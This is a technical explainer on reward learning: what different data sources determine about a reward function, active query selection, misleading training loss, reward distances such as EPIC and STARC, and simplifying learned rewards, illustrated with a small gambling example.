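The diagram shows which data are good enough for which use of the reward, because each use is also something computed from the reward. The trajectories that optimal policies produce lie below almost everything else in the diagram, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that almost any of these sources is enough to find and deploy an optimal policy in the same environment. The notable exception is noiseless comparisons, which can leave the best action undetermined when outcomes are random.

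### What an optimal policy determines

Theorem 3.2 in their paper states that the set of optimal policies determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. For a change from R₁ to R₂, the definition requires a function Ψ on the states and compares Ψ(s) with E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)], the value of taking action a once and then collecting Ψ from the next state onwards. No action may be worth more than Ψ(s), and only the actions that are best under R₁ are worth exactly that much. Since every state has at least one best action,

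Ψ(s) = maxₐ E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)].

This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂. Its only solution is the optimal value function V₂⋆, so Ψ = V₂⋆. The actions that reach the maximum are the optimal actions under R₂, and by the definition they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two reward functions have the same optimal actions in every state, Ψ = V₂⋆ satisfies the definition.

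We can use the condition to construct every reward function with the same optimal policies. We choose any Ψ that is zero at the end, give each best action an expected reward of Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and give every other action an expected reward below what that formula yields for it. In the example, we could choose Ψ(A) = 50, Ψ(B) = −7, Ψ(W) = 10 and Ψ(L) = 0. The reward must then be 10 for leaving W, 0 for leaving L, and −7 for the B transition. The rewards for reaching W and L by gambling can be anything that averages 50 − 0.9 × 5 = 45.5, and the reward for playing safe can be anything below 50. These rewards are very different from the original ones, but gambling is still the best action at A.

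The theorem assumes that we see either all optimal policies or one that takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. If playing safe gave a reward of 2, it would tie with gambling, and an optimal agent might gamble every time. An observer who allowed for this possibility could never rule out a tie. The reward function that is zero everywhere makes all actions tie, so any behaviour is optimal under it, as Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000.

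Skalse and colleagues also assume that the probabilities of tied actions carry no information. Otherwise a demonstrator could in principle encode the whole reward function in the digits of a single probability.

Recordings of an optimal agent reveal less than its policy does, because they show only the states it visits. Suppose A had a third action that led to a new state C, and the agent never took it. The recordings would hardly constrain the rewards at C. A learner could even assign C a very high value, provided that the reward for the transition into C was low enough to keep the third action from being optimal.

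### What the ranking of all policies determines

Training often falls short of an optimal policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole policy order may be prudent. Suppose A has a third action, "sleep", which gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to the end. If a learned reward function gives 1.5 for sleeping and is otherwise correct, gambling is still the best action. But an agent that fails to learn to gamble will sleep instead of playing safe, and get a true reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

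Skalse proves that the only changes to a reward function that preserve the order of policies by expected return are potential shaping, successor-state redistribution, positive scaling and combinations of these. Redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, shaping lowers every return by the average potential of the starting states, and scaling multiplies every return by the same positive number.

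To see why no other change works, write a policy's expected return as a sum over transitions, in which each reward is multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. These expected numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. The expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set. Two linear functions that rank all points of a convex set in the same order differ only by a positive factor c and an added constant. The reward D = R₂ − cR₁ therefore gives every policy the same expected return. If every state is reachable, this means that no action is better than another under D in any state. If V is the value function for D, then

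E[D(s, a, s′)] = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] for every s and a.

The right-hand side is the expected shaping term for the potential Φ = −V, so D consists of potential shaping and a redistribution.

Comparisons of full trajectories and Boltzmann-rational policies both determine the policy order, because every change to the reward function that they can't detect is on this list. Optimal policies generally don't determine it. Skalse proves that every process, except one with a single state and two actions, has a pair of reward functions with the same optimal policies but different policy orders. The original example behaves like the exception, since the agent has only one real choice, between two actions. Adding "sleep" gives the agent two inferior actions, and the optimal policy doesn't reveal which of them is worse.

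### The surplus in the example

Each policy produces a lottery over trajectories, but most such lotteries don't come from any policy. Suppose the process starts at A half the time. A policy that gambles with probability p then produces the safe trajectory with probability ½(1 − p), W and L with probability ¼p each, and B with probability ½. Changing the policy changes only p. The comparisons determine how expected return changes when probability shifts between any trajectories, including shifts between L and W or between B and the safe trajectory, which no policy can make on their own.

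The table shows four changes to the reward function that leave the optimal policy the same but that comparisons of full trajectories would reveal at β = 1.

| Change | Effect on the evaluator | Demonstrator gambles | Best action at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.731 | gamble |
| W and L both pay 2 | prefers W to safe with probability 0.731, not 0.953 | 0.731 | gamble |
| B pays 3, not 1 | prefers safe to B with probability 0.119, not 0.5 | 0.731 | gamble |
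| "safe" pays 1.5, not 1 | prefers W to safe with probability 0.924, not 0.953 | 0.622 | gamble |
| all rewards double | prefers W to safe with probability 0.998, not 0.953 | 0.881 | gamble |

Neither the split between W and L nor the value of starting in B affects any decision in this process, because the environment determines both the gamble's outcome and the starting state. The comparison between A and B would matter to someone who could decide where the agent starts, such as a company choosing between two sites for a robot.

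The reward for playing safe affects the optimal decision only by being below 2. An optimal policy would gamble whether that reward was 1.99 or −1,000. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals exactly how much worse playing safe is than gambling, because the smaller the gap, the more often the demonstrator plays safe. The exact value matters if gambling becomes unavailable and the agent has to choose between playing safe and another action with a reward of 1.2.

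If β is known, the demonstrator also reveals the reward's scale, but neither the optimal policies nor the order of policies depends on the scale. It does matter when a developer adds the reward to another term, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

### Counting the surplus

The surplus grows quickly with the size of the process. For a process with 10 states, 4 actions, one starting state, a discount below 1 and no terminal states, in which every action can lead to every state, the reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Skalse and colleagues don't count how many of these each data source determines, but the counts follow from their theorems.

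Comparisons of full trajectories leave k-initial potential shaping undetermined. With one starting state, every potential is k-initial for some k, so we can choose the potential of each of the 10 states freely. Different potentials always change the rewards differently. If two had the same effect, their difference Φ would satisfy γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0 for every transition, including those from a state to itself, which would force Φ to be zero. Since every transition is reachable, the comparisons leave exactly these 10 dimensions free.

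A Boltzmann-rational policy leaves the same 10 potentials free and also allows redistribution. There are 40 state-action pairs, each with 10 possible outcomes. For each pair we can change nine of the rewards freely, and the tenth must then keep the average the same, which adds 40 × 9 = 360 dimensions. We have already seen that zero is the only shaping that is also a redistribution, so the total is 370 dimensions.

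| Data | Dimensions left free | Dimensions determined |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of all fragments | 0 | 400 |
| Comparisons of full trajectories, 10 starting states | 1 | 399 |
| Comparisons of full trajectories, 1 starting state | 10 | 390 |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | 370 | 30 |
| Policy order | 371 | 29 |
| Optimal policies, if no actions tie | 400 | 0 |

If the process can start in any of the 10 states, the potential must have the same value in all of them, and only that value is free. The demonstrator's policy doesn't depend on the starting states, so it leaves 370 dimensions free in either case.

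The 30 numbers that the policy determines are the advantages. In each state the best action has an advantage of 0, and the other three actions can have any advantage of 0 or less. This agrees with Skalse, who finds that a reward space with S states and A actions has S(A − 1) dimensions left after removing shaping and redistribution. The policy order loses one more dimension because it doesn't depend on the reward's scale, assuming some policies are better than others under the reward function.

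An optimal policy without ties imposes only inequalities on the rewards. Small enough changes to the 400 numbers leave the policy the same, so the equivalence class of rewards that share it has all 400 dimensions. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to choose one action in each of 10 states, so 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to specify the policy.

The gap between evaluator and demonstrator grows with the number of states. Comparisons with one starting state determine 13 times as many numbers as the demonstrator's policy does when there are 10 states, and 133 times as many when there are 100 (39,900 against 300).

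All of this surplus comes from random outcomes. If each action in a given state always led to the same next state, only 40 rewards would matter. With one starting state and all states reachable, both the comparisons and the policy would determine 30 of them. With 10 starting states, the comparisons would determine 39.

Restricting rewards to the form R(s, a) also reduces the number of rewards to 40, but comparisons still reveal more than an optimal policy needs if outcomes are random. The policy leaves 10 dimensions free, because shaping and redistribution together can produce a reward of this form from any potential. Comparisons leave only 1, because the shaping term must be the same for every next state. Every state is a possible next state, so the potential must be constant.

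These counts give every reward equal weight, so the reward for a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as the reward for the most common one, although the rare outcome's reward has almost no effect on any policy's expected return.

### Does the remaining ambiguity matter?

The ambiguity is harmless for choosing a policy. Skalse calls it unproblematic for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, because a learner with unlimited data finds a reward function that ranks policies in the same order as the true one, and so has the same optimal policies. The distance between the two reward functions is then zero under his measure, which bounds how much return is lost by optimising the wrong one. When every state is reachable, comparisons of full trajectories leave even less ambiguity, so the same conclusion holds for them. On this view, most of the 390 numbers are irrelevant to the engineer, and so are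 the 10 that remain free.

Skalse attaches two conditions to this conclusion. The agent must use the reward in the environment where the learner learned it, since redistribution can make a learned reward arbitrarily wrong when the transition probabilities change. The data must also come from the assumed model of behaviour, which he considers unrealistic.

He also distinguishes between learning a reward function to copy someone's behaviour and learning it to understand what they want. A reward learned for copying only has to produce the right behaviour, but one learned for understanding should match the person's actual preferences. Someone who is indifferent between W and L has different preferences from someone who cares greatly about reaching W, even if both always gamble.

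Skalse works out exactly which errors in a learner's model of a demonstrator are tolerable. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still finds the right optimal policies as long as the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it is only guaranteed to recover the policy order if the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational and the sole error is in the value of β. With "sleep" available, if a demonstrator gambled 55% of the time, slept 25% and played safe 20%, the learner would find the right best action but wrongly rank sleeping above playing safe.

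The tolerance for demonstrators doesn't extend to comparisons. Suppose W gives a reward of 20 instead of 4, but gambling reaches it only one time in ten, so gambling is still worth 2 and playing safe 1. Suppose also that people answer or act at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and that the learner doesn't account for this.

A demonstrator who knows the odds gambles with probability 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 ≈ 0.708. This is still more than half, so the learner correctly concludes that gambling is better.

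The evaluator prefers W to safe with probability 0.95, because with a gap of 19 it almost never makes a mistake except when it answers at random. The learner treats the log-odds as the gap and infers 2.94. The evaluator prefers safe to L with probability 0.708, from which the learner infers a gap of 0.89 instead of 1. The learner therefore estimates that gambling is worth 0.1 × 2.94 − 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ −0.5 relative to playing safe, and recommends playing safe.

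The demonstrator has already weighed the large, unlikely gain against the small, likely loss, so the learner only has to see which action is more common. A learner given comparisons has to do this weighing itself, so it needs the size of each gap, and an error in the assumed noise changes its estimates of those sizes.

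## What does it cost to learn more than the policy needs?

The decision at A depends only on the sign of x + y, where x = 3 and y = −1 are the gaps of W and L from safe. The policy doesn't need the separate values of the gaps or any information about B. Learning them does no harm if the number of answers is unlimited, but if it is limited, each answer used this way leaves one fewer for the decision at A.

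Finding the sign of x + y takes far fewer answers than estimating all three log-odds precisely. If an evaluator answers the same question n times and picks one option with probability P, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)). With β = 1, reducing this error to 0.1 for each comparison takes about 2,210 answers for W against safe, 510 for L against safe and 400 for B against safe, or 3,120 in total. To find the sign of x + y, a standard error of 1 for the sum is small enough, because the true sum is 2, or two standard errors from zero. This takes about 33 answers for W against safe and 16 for L against safe, or 49 in total.

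The other questions help little. Comparing W with L reveals x − y, which doesn't determine the sign of x + y. Questions about B can reveal x indirectly, since W's lead over B plus B's lead over safe equals x, but comparing W with safe directly takes fewer comparisons.

Collecting fewer answers can lead to the wrong action if the environment changes. Suppose gambling later reaches W only one time in ten, so that it is worth 0.1x + 0.9y = −0.6 relative to playing safe. Estimating this value from the same 49 answers gives a standard error of about 0.51, which leaves roughly a 12% chance of recommending the wrong action.

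### Choosing the questions

Active learning algorithms use earlier answers to choose each new question. The learner starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, called its belief, and updates it after every answer. The usual rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the one expected to most reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function's parameters. This rule gives all parameters equal importance, whether or not they affect decisions.

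Suppose a learner already knows that W returns 4 and L returns 0. It thinks that safe returns either 1 or 3 and that B returns either −3 or 3, with all combinations equally likely. Comparing B with L almost settles B's return, with an expected gain of 0.72 bits. Comparing safe with L gains only 0.07 bits, because the evaluator will probably prefer safe in either case. A learner that maximizes information gain therefore asks about B, although only the return of safe matters for the decision. It would soon finish with B and move on, but if the reward function had hundreds of irrelevant parameters, it could use up its whole budget on them.

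*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) studies robots that learn which paths a user prefers. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of features, and the robot doesn't know the weights. The researchers drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the cost of the resulting paths fell into a few narrow clusters, because many different weights lead to the same best path.

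The learner therefore chooses questions by regret. Let P be the best path under one plausible set of weights and Q the best path under another. The regret of P is its cost under Q's weights divided by the cost of Q under the same weights. A regret of 1.2 means that P would cost 20% more than necessary if Q's weights were the true ones. The learner adds the regret of P to the regret of Q, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two sets of weights, and shows the user the pair with the highest result. Each answer is then evidence against one of two paths that would have high regret if the robot followed the wrong one. Users can usually judge these pairs easily, since the paths' costs differ greatly.

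In simulations, this method found good paths with fewer questions than a competing method, and its errors predicted the robot's behaviour in new scenarios better than errors in the weights did. The users were also simulated, so it is still a conjecture that people would find the questions easy. The learner also assumes that users err at a constant rate, no matter how similar the paths are. Answers with a constant error rate reveal only the order of the trajectories, but that is enough to find the best path when the outcome of every action is certain.

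When outcomes are random, a single recording can't represent a policy. The two rival policies in the example are gambling and playing safe, and a recording of a gamble shows either W or L. The evaluator would have to compare the policies themselves, perhaps after watching many recordings of each.

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the learner still chooses questions by information gain, but it measures how much each one reveals about the differences in return between the policies that could be optimal. In the example, those policies are gambling and playing safe at A. Starting at B contributes the same amount to both returns, so it cancels, and a question that informs the learner only about B has no value by this measure.

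Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that the regret method needs a fast way to find the best behaviour for any reward function, which many tasks lack. They let the designer choose a score m(R, R′) for how well two reward functions agree, and learn the reward only up to differences that the score ignores. Ideally the learner would choose questions that maximise the expected agreement between its belief and the true reward function. Since it doesn't know the true one, it uses the expected agreement between two reward functions drawn independently from its belief. Once all plausible reward functions agree, further questions don't improve the score, even if the parameters are still uncertain.

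Planning a whole series of questions is intractable, so the learner picks the best next question Q. Its value simplifies to

value(Q) = Σ E[P(q | Q, R) P(q | Q, R′) m(R, R′)] / E[P(q | Q, R)], summed over the possible answers q,

where R and R′ come from the belief before the question. The product of probabilities gives more weight to pairs of reward functions that both predict the answer, which has the same effect as updating the belief. The learner can therefore draw one sample of reward functions and reuse it for every candidate question, instead of drawing a new sample for every possible answer.

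In the example, let m be 0 if two reward functions have the same best action at A and −1 if they don't. The value of a question is then minus the probability that two reward functions drawn from the updated belief have different best actions at A. Before any question, that probability is 0.5.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Chance of disagreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B or L? | 0.72 | 0.50 |
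| safe or B? | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| safe or L? | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| gambling or playing safe, as policies? | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The question about B and L has the highest information gain but doesn't help with the decision at all. Among comparisons of single recordings, safe against L and safe against W tie for best. Comparing whole policies is better still, if the evaluator can judge them by their expected returns.

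Ellis and colleagues show that their formula reduces to ordinary information gain when the score is the logarithm of the updated probability of the parameters. They also prove that choosing one question at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible improvement if the score has a suitable diminishing-returns property. They note that the usual criteria in active reward learning lack this property.

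Their experiments use three agreement scores. The first measures whether each reward function predicts the choices that follow from the other. The second is the negative EPIC distance, which ignores potential shaping and scale. The third compares the probabilities that a Boltzmann evaluator would assign to a set of trajectories under each reward function. They tested the method by learning a reward in one domain and using it in another.

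| Test | Questions about | Use of the learned reward | Unknown reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | trajectories with 15 random features | trajectories in which 10 features are close to −1 or 1 | weights of the features |
| Feeding robot | a simulated Sawyer arm | a simulated Jaco arm | target position of the spoon |
| Reddit comments | a forum for veterinary advice | a forum for philosophy questions | weights of readability, sentiment and relevance scores |

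In all three tests, their method learned rewards that agreed better with the true reward in the second domain than those learned by information gain, by up to 85%. The tests don't show how much of this advantage comes from ignoring irrelevant parameters and how much comes from using examples from the second domain, which information gain doesn't use. All answers came from a simulated Boltzmann evaluator, tuned so that about 95% of its choices matched the true reward, and the Reddit test used randomly generated preferences instead of those of real readers. On the Reddit comments, the score based on predicted choices beat the trajectory-based score even on the trajectory-based measure, so matching the score to the goal doesn't guarantee the best result.

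The method also has a weakness because it uses a substitute for the true reward. If the learner's model of the evaluator is wrong, its belief can settle on a group of reward functions that agree with one another but not with the true reward. The learner would then stop asking useful questions.

### When a low training loss hides a bad policy

Pukdee and colleagues showed that a reward model's excess loss, the part not due to the evaluator's randomness, is the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. This excess loss does not depend on what a policy would do with the reward.

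We can calculate the effect of particular errors. Suppose again that W has a reward of 20 and gambling reaches it one time in ten, so gambling is worth 2 on average and playing safe is worth 1. The six pairs of trajectories appear equally often, and β = 1. One model gives W a reward of 9 instead of 20, and another gives B a reward of 2 instead of 1.

| Error | Excess loss per comparison (nats) | Learned best action at A | True return lost at A |
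|---|---|---|---|
| W pays 9, not 20 | 0.00013 | safe | 1 |
| B pays 2, not 1 | 0.034 | gamble | 0 |

The harmless error about B increases the loss roughly 250 times as much as the harmful error about W. A model with limited capacity would therefore give up accuracy about W to gain accuracy about B, and the agent would then always take the worse action at A.

The error about W barely changes the loss because the evaluator prefers W to safe almost every time under either reward. Gambling is worthwhile only if W leads safe by more than 9, and at a lead of exactly 9 the evaluator would pick safe about once in 8,100 answers. An experimenter would need about 24,000 answers in a row for W to be 95% confident that the lead is more than 9. With a trajectory whose return lies between the two, far fewer answers would be enough, as we saw earlier, but the recordings may not include one.

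The loss can also stay low when the model is wrong about a rare pair. For example, we can return to the original rewards and give A the third action from the last section, sleeping, with a true reward of 0.5. If the model gives sleeping a reward of 5 and only one comparison in a thousand involves it, each time against safe, the excess loss is about 0.0018 nats. A model that gives both options equal probability in every comparison has a loss of 0.69 nats. But an agent trained on the first model's reward will always sleep at A and get 0.5 instead of 2, the largest drop in reward possible there.

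Testing the model on new comparisons from the same source doesn't expose this error, since sleeping is equally rare among them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to test sets in general in *STARC*. Optimising a reward function changes the distribution of behaviour, so accuracy on the old distribution doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new one. Training makes the problem worse because it steers the agent towards the actions the model overrates.

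None of this contradicts the identifiability theorems. If every pair appears in the data and the excess loss falls to exactly zero, the differences in return are correct, and so is the best policy. But the loss a developer would have to reach depends on the size of the largest gap and the frequency of the rarest important pair, and the developer usually knows neither.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

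One alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how it performs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives two reasons why this can mislead. The policy may perform badly because the training algorithm failed, even though the reward was right, or it may perform well even though the reward was wrong. Suppose a user ranks three destinations, and the learner swaps the second and third. The agent still goes to the user's first choice, but if that becomes unavailable, it goes to the third.

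A reward distance compares two reward functions directly. It should be zero for functions that differ only in ways that don't matter, so its definition depends on which equivalence class it ignores. The EPIC distance, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced, ignores potential shaping and positive scaling. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version. Let μ(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when a fixed distribution supplies the action and the next state, whatever the environment allows. The standard version is

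C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γμ(s′) − μ(s) − γμ̄,

where μ̄ is the average of μ over all states. This is potential shaping with μ as the potential, together with a constant. If R already contains some shaping, μ changes in the opposite direction and removes it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over random transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

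STARC distances, from the paper by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, also ignore successor-state redistribution. One of their standard versions is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value function of any fixed policy and S′ comes from the environment's transition probabilities. This is shaping with V as the potential, followed by an average over the next state. The result is the advantage of each action under the fixed policy. The method then divides each standard version by its size and measures the distance between them. If all states are reachable, the distance is zero if and only if the two reward functions put all policies in the same order.

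In the example, suppose the fixed policy gambles half the time. The original reward gives V(A) = 1.5, so its standard version is −0.5 for playing safe, 0.5 for gambling and 0 elsewhere. The even split of 2 for W and 2 for L gives the same numbers, and so do the shaped rewards from the k-initial shaping table, where every reward had changed.

The next table compares the original reward with four altered ones. If we use Euclidean length for both the size and the distance, STARC ranges from 0 to 2. For the EPIC column, we assume that the shaping also applies to impossible transitions.

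| Altered reward | EPIC | STARC, W reached half the time | STARC, W reached one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-initial shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all rewards doubled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W and L both pay 2 | above 0 | 0 | 2 |
| W pays 1.5, not 4 | above 0 | 2 | 0 |

STARC gives the right result for each environment, since its distance is 2 exactly where the altered reward reverses the decision at A. EPIC gives the same result for every environment and counts both changes as real differences.

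EPIC's sensitivity to redistribution can also hide a serious error. Suppose the true reward is 102 for W, −98 for L and 1 for safe, and the learned reward differs only in giving 3 for safe. Gambling has an expected reward of 2, so it is optimal under the true reward, but safe is optimal under the learned one. The STARC distance is 2. The EPIC distance is close to 0 because the large rewards for W and L dominate the correlation, and it shrinks further if we raise the reward for W and lower the reward for L by the same amount in both functions.

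Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that this can happen in every environment. They start with a reward function and its exact opposite, shrink both to near zero, and add to each a large redistribution in the same direction. The two functions still have opposite policy orders, but their EPIC distance can be arbitrarily small.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* does prove an upper bound on the regret, the true return lost by using a policy that is optimal for the learned reward R_B instead of the true reward R_A:

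regret ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and K grows when the optimal policies make transitions that the distance rarely samples. The bound is correct, but it is proportional to the size of the rewards. With rewards of about 100, it is far too loose to rule out a loss of 1, which is all there is to lose at A. STARC distances bound the regret as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. They also give a lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies exists for which trusting the wrong reward is costly.

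EPIC gives no such lower bound. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show this with two reward functions that are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first gives a reward of 1 if the action leads to one state and a small positive reward if it leads to another, and the second swaps the two rewards. In any single environment, both functions rank policies the same way, by how often they take that action, yet the EPIC distance between them is above zero. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* points out that no distance could give a lower bound for all environments, because in some environments actions have no effect and every policy has the same return.

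*STARC* tested 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random processes with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. The tests measured regret in the same environment used to calculate the STARC distance, where it should do better. The choice of norm also mattered a lot. One variant of EPIC fell to a correlation of 0.052, and one that removed only shaping did as well as STARC when the norm gave little weight to unlikely transitions.

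Estimating a STARC distance by sampling is less reliable. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its opposite was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order, but a developer couldn't use a single estimate to certify that a reward is correct.

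STARC is therefore the better choice for a fixed environment. It also works if the agent will move to a new environment that the developer can already simulate, because the calculation can use the new transition probabilities. If the developer doesn't know those probabilities, EPIC has an advantage because it doesn't ignore redistribution, and the split between W and L may come to matter.

EPIC also ignores k-initial shaping, which is the only way that two models fitting the same unlimited comparisons of full trajectories can differ on reachable transitions. But EPIC also samples unreachable and even impossible transitions, where a learned reward is a guess. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this objection and proposes a distance, DARD, that uses the environment's transition probabilities when it removes shaping. DARD doesn't remove redistribution, and Skalse,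 Motwani and colleagues find that it can still be affected by rewards on impossible transitions. In the random processes, DARD's correlation with regret was 0.782, about the same as EPIC's.

All of these distances require comparison with a true reward, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. Muslimani and colleagues propose a score that needs only a person's ranking of some trajectories, but it can't detect errors that leave this ranking unchanged.

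### Choosing one reward function from a class

Some rewards in an equivalence class are easier for people to understand than others. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search the class of a learned reward for the member that is easiest to read. They allow only potential shaping, because it preserves the policy order in every environment, and train a small neural network to find the potential. The training minimises either the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, or the average change between consecutive rewards, which favours smooth ones. They also tried logarithmic versions of both. The method doesn't use the internals of the learned reward model, so it works with any model.

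The example is small enough to solve by hand. The shaped rewards from the earlier table are −1, 2.9, −2.9, −1, 1 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 9.8. For the original rewards the sum is 6. Choosing Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(W) = Φ(L) = 0 for the original rewards gives the smallest possible sum, 4:

| Transition | Shaped reward | Sparsest equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, safe, end | −1 | 0 |
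| A, gamble, W | 2.9 | 3 |
| A, gamble, L | −2.9 | −1 |
| W to the end | −1 | 0 |
| L to the end | 1 | 0 |
| B to the end | −1 | 0 |

The nonzero rewards equal the gaps of W and L from the safe trajectory, and B's gap of 0 also appears. The misleading reward of 1 for leaving L is gone.

Jenner and Gleave note that a wider class is acceptable if the reward will serve only one task in one environment. If we also allow redistribution, the sum falls to 1, and the only nonzero reward is −1 for playing safe, which is the advantage of that action. This reward makes clear what the policy needs, but an agent that used it after the odds fell to one in ten would wrongly keep gambling.

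In a 10 × 10 grid world, Jenner and Gleave started with a reward of 1 for reaching a corner and disguised it in several ways, including with random potentials. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. It also recovered a denser reward that favoured a particular path to the goal. These tests favoured the method because a simple equivalent reward was known to exist.

The method worked less well on learned rewards. Reward models trained on simulated comparisons in the same grid world still looked very noisy after the search, and models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward. The method did better on mountain car, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. There it made reward models trained on comparisons noticeably simpler, although some noise remained. When the method was applied to shaped versions of the true reward, most of the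 results were free of noise, so the paper concludes that the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned models.

This is also useful evidence about the theory. With unlimited comparisons, a search over potentials should recover a simple reward if one exists. The noise left after the search therefore comes from limited data or imperfect training, and it may affect the policy.

Members of a class also differ in how easily an agent can learn from them. If we shape a reward with its own optimal value function as the potential, the expected reward of each action becomes

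E[R(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′)] − V⋆(s) = A⋆(s, a).

An agent that considers only the next reward will then act optimally, since the best actions have an expected reward of 0 and all other actions have a negative expected reward. If the only reward were at a distant goal, the same agent would wander at random until it reached the goal by chance. A bad potential can reward steps in the wrong direction until later losses cancel those rewards.

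Developers would therefore often prefer a sparse version of a reward for inspection and a dense version for training. Using both is legitimate in theory because they have the same optimal policies. Jenner and Gleave warn that it can mislead in practice, since a training algorithm that falls short of the optimum may learn different behaviour from each. Someone who approves the sparse version has checked only the optimal behaviour, not what an imperfect agent will learn from the dense version.
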